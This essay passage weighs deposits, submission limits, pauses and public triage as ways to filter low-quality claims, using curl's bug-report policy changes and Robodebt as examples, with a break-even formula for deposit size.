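A refundable deposit would make the claimant share the cost of being wrong. If the claimant loses a deposit D when the claim fails, sending it pays only if

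pR > c + (1 − p)D

which rearranges to

p > (c + D) / (R + D)

With curl's old average reward of $1,150 and a report that costs a dollar, a $50 deposit would discourage claims with less than about a 4% chance of being right. Raising that threshold to 27%, the break-even point in the valve example, would take a deposit of about $425. A security company could easily afford that, but a student who had found a real security hole and was 95% sure of it might not have the money, so the deposit would select for wealth as well as confidence. Since curl no longer pays rewards, anyone reporting purely for money would have no reason to pay a deposit.

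Stenberg rejected charging for reports partly because a fee would keep out some people with legitimate findings. Collecting and refunding money across borders would also have added to the maintainers' work. When the verdict is a matter of judgement, an honest claimant could lose a deposit because of who happened to grade the claim, since even financial experts often disagreed about GPT-5's claims of inconsistency. A receiver that keeps lost deposits also gains by rejecting claims.

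A project can limit how many submissions each person makes without charging money. In October 2026, curl cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor can have open at once to two, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. A limit like this gives people a reason to send their best work first, though they can evade it with extra accounts. It also delays true claims along with false ones. If Anthropic had been allowed to send only the finding it rated most serious, curl would have received one confirmed vulnerability and missed four.

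The strictest limit is to accept no reports at all, as curl did for a month in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg reported that they recovered their energy and that no emergency occurred, though nobody could yet know whether an attacker had benefited. A permanent refusal would be much riskier. That autumn, a report revealed a flaw serious enough for curl to bring forward its next release. It was only the third flaw curl had rated "high" or worse since 2021.

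Since 26 October, curl has instead handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where volunteers can help assess them. This spreads the work without turning anyone away, and it suits claims about software. It would be a bad way to handle a claim that a named inspector falsified a record, because the accusation could harm the inspector before anyone had read the log.

Fees and limits also depend on who counts as the claimant. A welfare recipient who disputes a debt is claiming that the government's figures are wrong, and a deposit on such disputes would have made Robodebt even harder to challenge. A fairer rule would let people contest records about themselves for free and charge organisations that send out claims in bulk, because they can spread the cost over thousands of claims and improve the system that makes them.
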